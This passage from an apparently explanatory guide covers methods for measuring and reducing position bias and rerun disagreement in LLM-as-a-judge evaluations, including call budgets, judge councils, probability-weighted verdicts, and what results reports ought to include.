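| 2,000 | One, in a random order | 1.1 points | None |
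| 1,000 | One in each order | 1.2 points | Swap |
| 500 | Two in each order | 1.5 points | Swap and rerun |
| 200 | Five in each order | 2.1 points | Swap and rerun |
| 100 | Ten in each order | 2.9 points | Swap and rerun |

Randomizing the order is slightly more precise than showing each pair in both orders, but it can't reveal how many verdicts depend on order. Two runs in each order are enough to estimate both disagreement rates, but five or ten also show whether the changes are concentrated on a few questions.

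A mixed plan can do both. The tester could spend 1,000 of the calls on 500 questions, once in each order, and the other 1,000 on ten more runs in each order for 50 of those questions. The 50 should be a random sample. If the tester picked questions because their verdicts had changed, the sample would overstate the rerun disagreement across all 500.

These calculations leave out the work of adding a question, which needs answers and perhaps a human label. If the questions are fixed, extra runs still reduce chance variation. They matter more when a single verdict has consequences, such as when it will become a training label. In that case the tester can stop early on clear comparisons and use the remaining calls on close ones.

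Another option is to add judges. Zhao and colleagues simulated councils of different sizes by resampling verdicts. With fewer than about 20 to 30 dilemmas, adding dilemmas improved the ranking more than adding judges did. With more dilemmas than that, adding judges helped more, though the gains from either became small beyond about 50 dilemmas and nine judges. Adding a judge helps more than rerunning the same one, because the new judge's position bias may point the other way. A majority vote of all 20 judges gave the same result in both orders 75.3% of the time, compared with 49.2% for the average judge.

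### Using all the judge's odds

Two answers can tie on a judge's most likely score but differ on its mean score. Suppose a judge scores answers X and Y separately, giving X a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and Y a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, but X wins on mean score, 7.4 to 6.6.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compares using the mean of a judge's score distribution with using its most likely score. It tests four judges from 2024 on pairs with human preference labels. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. In single-answer scoring, it did better mainly because the most likely scores could tie. On RewardBench, the most likely scores from Llama 3.1 8B were tied on 35% of pairs, and the mean picked the better answer on 69% of those.

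The same idea applies to swapped answers. Instead of choosing a verdict in each order and comparing the two, the tester can add the probabilities from both orders and choose once. In the worked example, X gets 0.88 + 0.27 = 1.15 and Y gets 0.12 + 0.73 = 0.85, so X wins, even though the first answer was the more likely choice in both orders. For Llama 3.1 8B, combining the orders before choosing raised accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%. A tie earned half a point, so a gain this large requires the separate verdicts to have tied on at least about a third of the pairs.

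However, the squared error rose from 0.240 to 0.265. When one answer is better, calling a tie gives a squared error of 0.5² = 0.25. Naming a winner gives 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, so it lowers the squared error only when it is right more than 75% of the time, whereas it improves accuracy at anything above 50%. The tester can avoid this trade-off by reporting the average probability instead of turning it into a winner. With the mean, accuracy was 73.2% whether the researchers combined the orders before or after, and the squared error was lower, at 0.207 to 0.222.

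In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) also add the probabilities from both orders, but they test whether the resulting verdicts contradict one another. With GPT-4o as the judge, the share of five-answer sets that contained a contradiction fell from 24.33% to 6.01%. The share of verdicts that matched the human-checked labels rose from 78.67% to 81.51%.

Both improvements partly reflect how the measures treat ties. The older method called every changed verdict a tie, and the accuracy measure counted a tie as wrong whenever the label named a winner. A contradiction could be a cycle, or it could be a case where X ties with Y, Y ties with Z, and X beats Z. The second pattern is reasonable if X is slightly better than Y and Y is slightly better than Z. A method that declares fewer ties will produce fewer such cases even if its judgements are no better.

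These methods get less information from a judge that writes its reasons first. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, written reasoning always narrowed the spread of the final verdict. For GPT-4o's pairwise choices on RewardBench, the average standard deviation fell from 0.065 to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out the reasoning is not always a good solution, because it often made the smaller judges much less accurate at choosing between two answers. If the judge needs to reason first, or the provider hides the probabilities, the tester can estimate them from the share of reruns that end in each verdict.

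### What to report

Many published results omit details that a reader needs to interpret a rate of changed verdicts. A report should state:

- the judge's exact version, the dates of the test, the temperature, the reasoning setting and whether the provider may have cached replies
- the full prompt, including the labels and, for a rubric, whether the tester balanced the order of criteria and scores
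- the number of questions, how the tester chose them and how close the answers were in quality
- the number of reruns in each order, for which Ayyagari recommends at least five
- the rerun disagreement and the swap disagreement, along with how often the first answer won in both orders and how often the second did
- whether the judge could declare a tie, what happened to changed verdicts and whether some votes counted more than others (Zhao and colleagues counted a strong preference as three wins)
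- the share of replies without a readable verdict, for each judge and each order
- for a defence stage, the exact wording of each report and how much of the first reply remained visible
- the individual verdicts, so that others can apply a different counting rule

Unreadable replies can remove a large part of the data. In a pilot by Ayyagari, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies hit the length limit before giving a readable verdict. When the main study required a fixed format, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid. If 24% of calls fail independently, only 58% of pairs have a verdict in both orders. If X wins 57% of the readable calls, its share of all calls could be between 43% and 67%, depending on how the missing verdicts would have gone.

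Finally, the report should give a confidence interval that treats each question as one unit, because reruns of a question are not independent evidence about other questions. The simplest method is to average all the calls for each question, then divide the standard deviation of those averages by the square root of the number of questions to get the standard error. If several pairs of answers share a prompt, they belong in the same unit. In the earlier example with 100 questions and ten runs in each order, this method gives a 95% interval of about ±5.7 percentage points, whereas treating the 2,000 calls as independent would give ±2.2.
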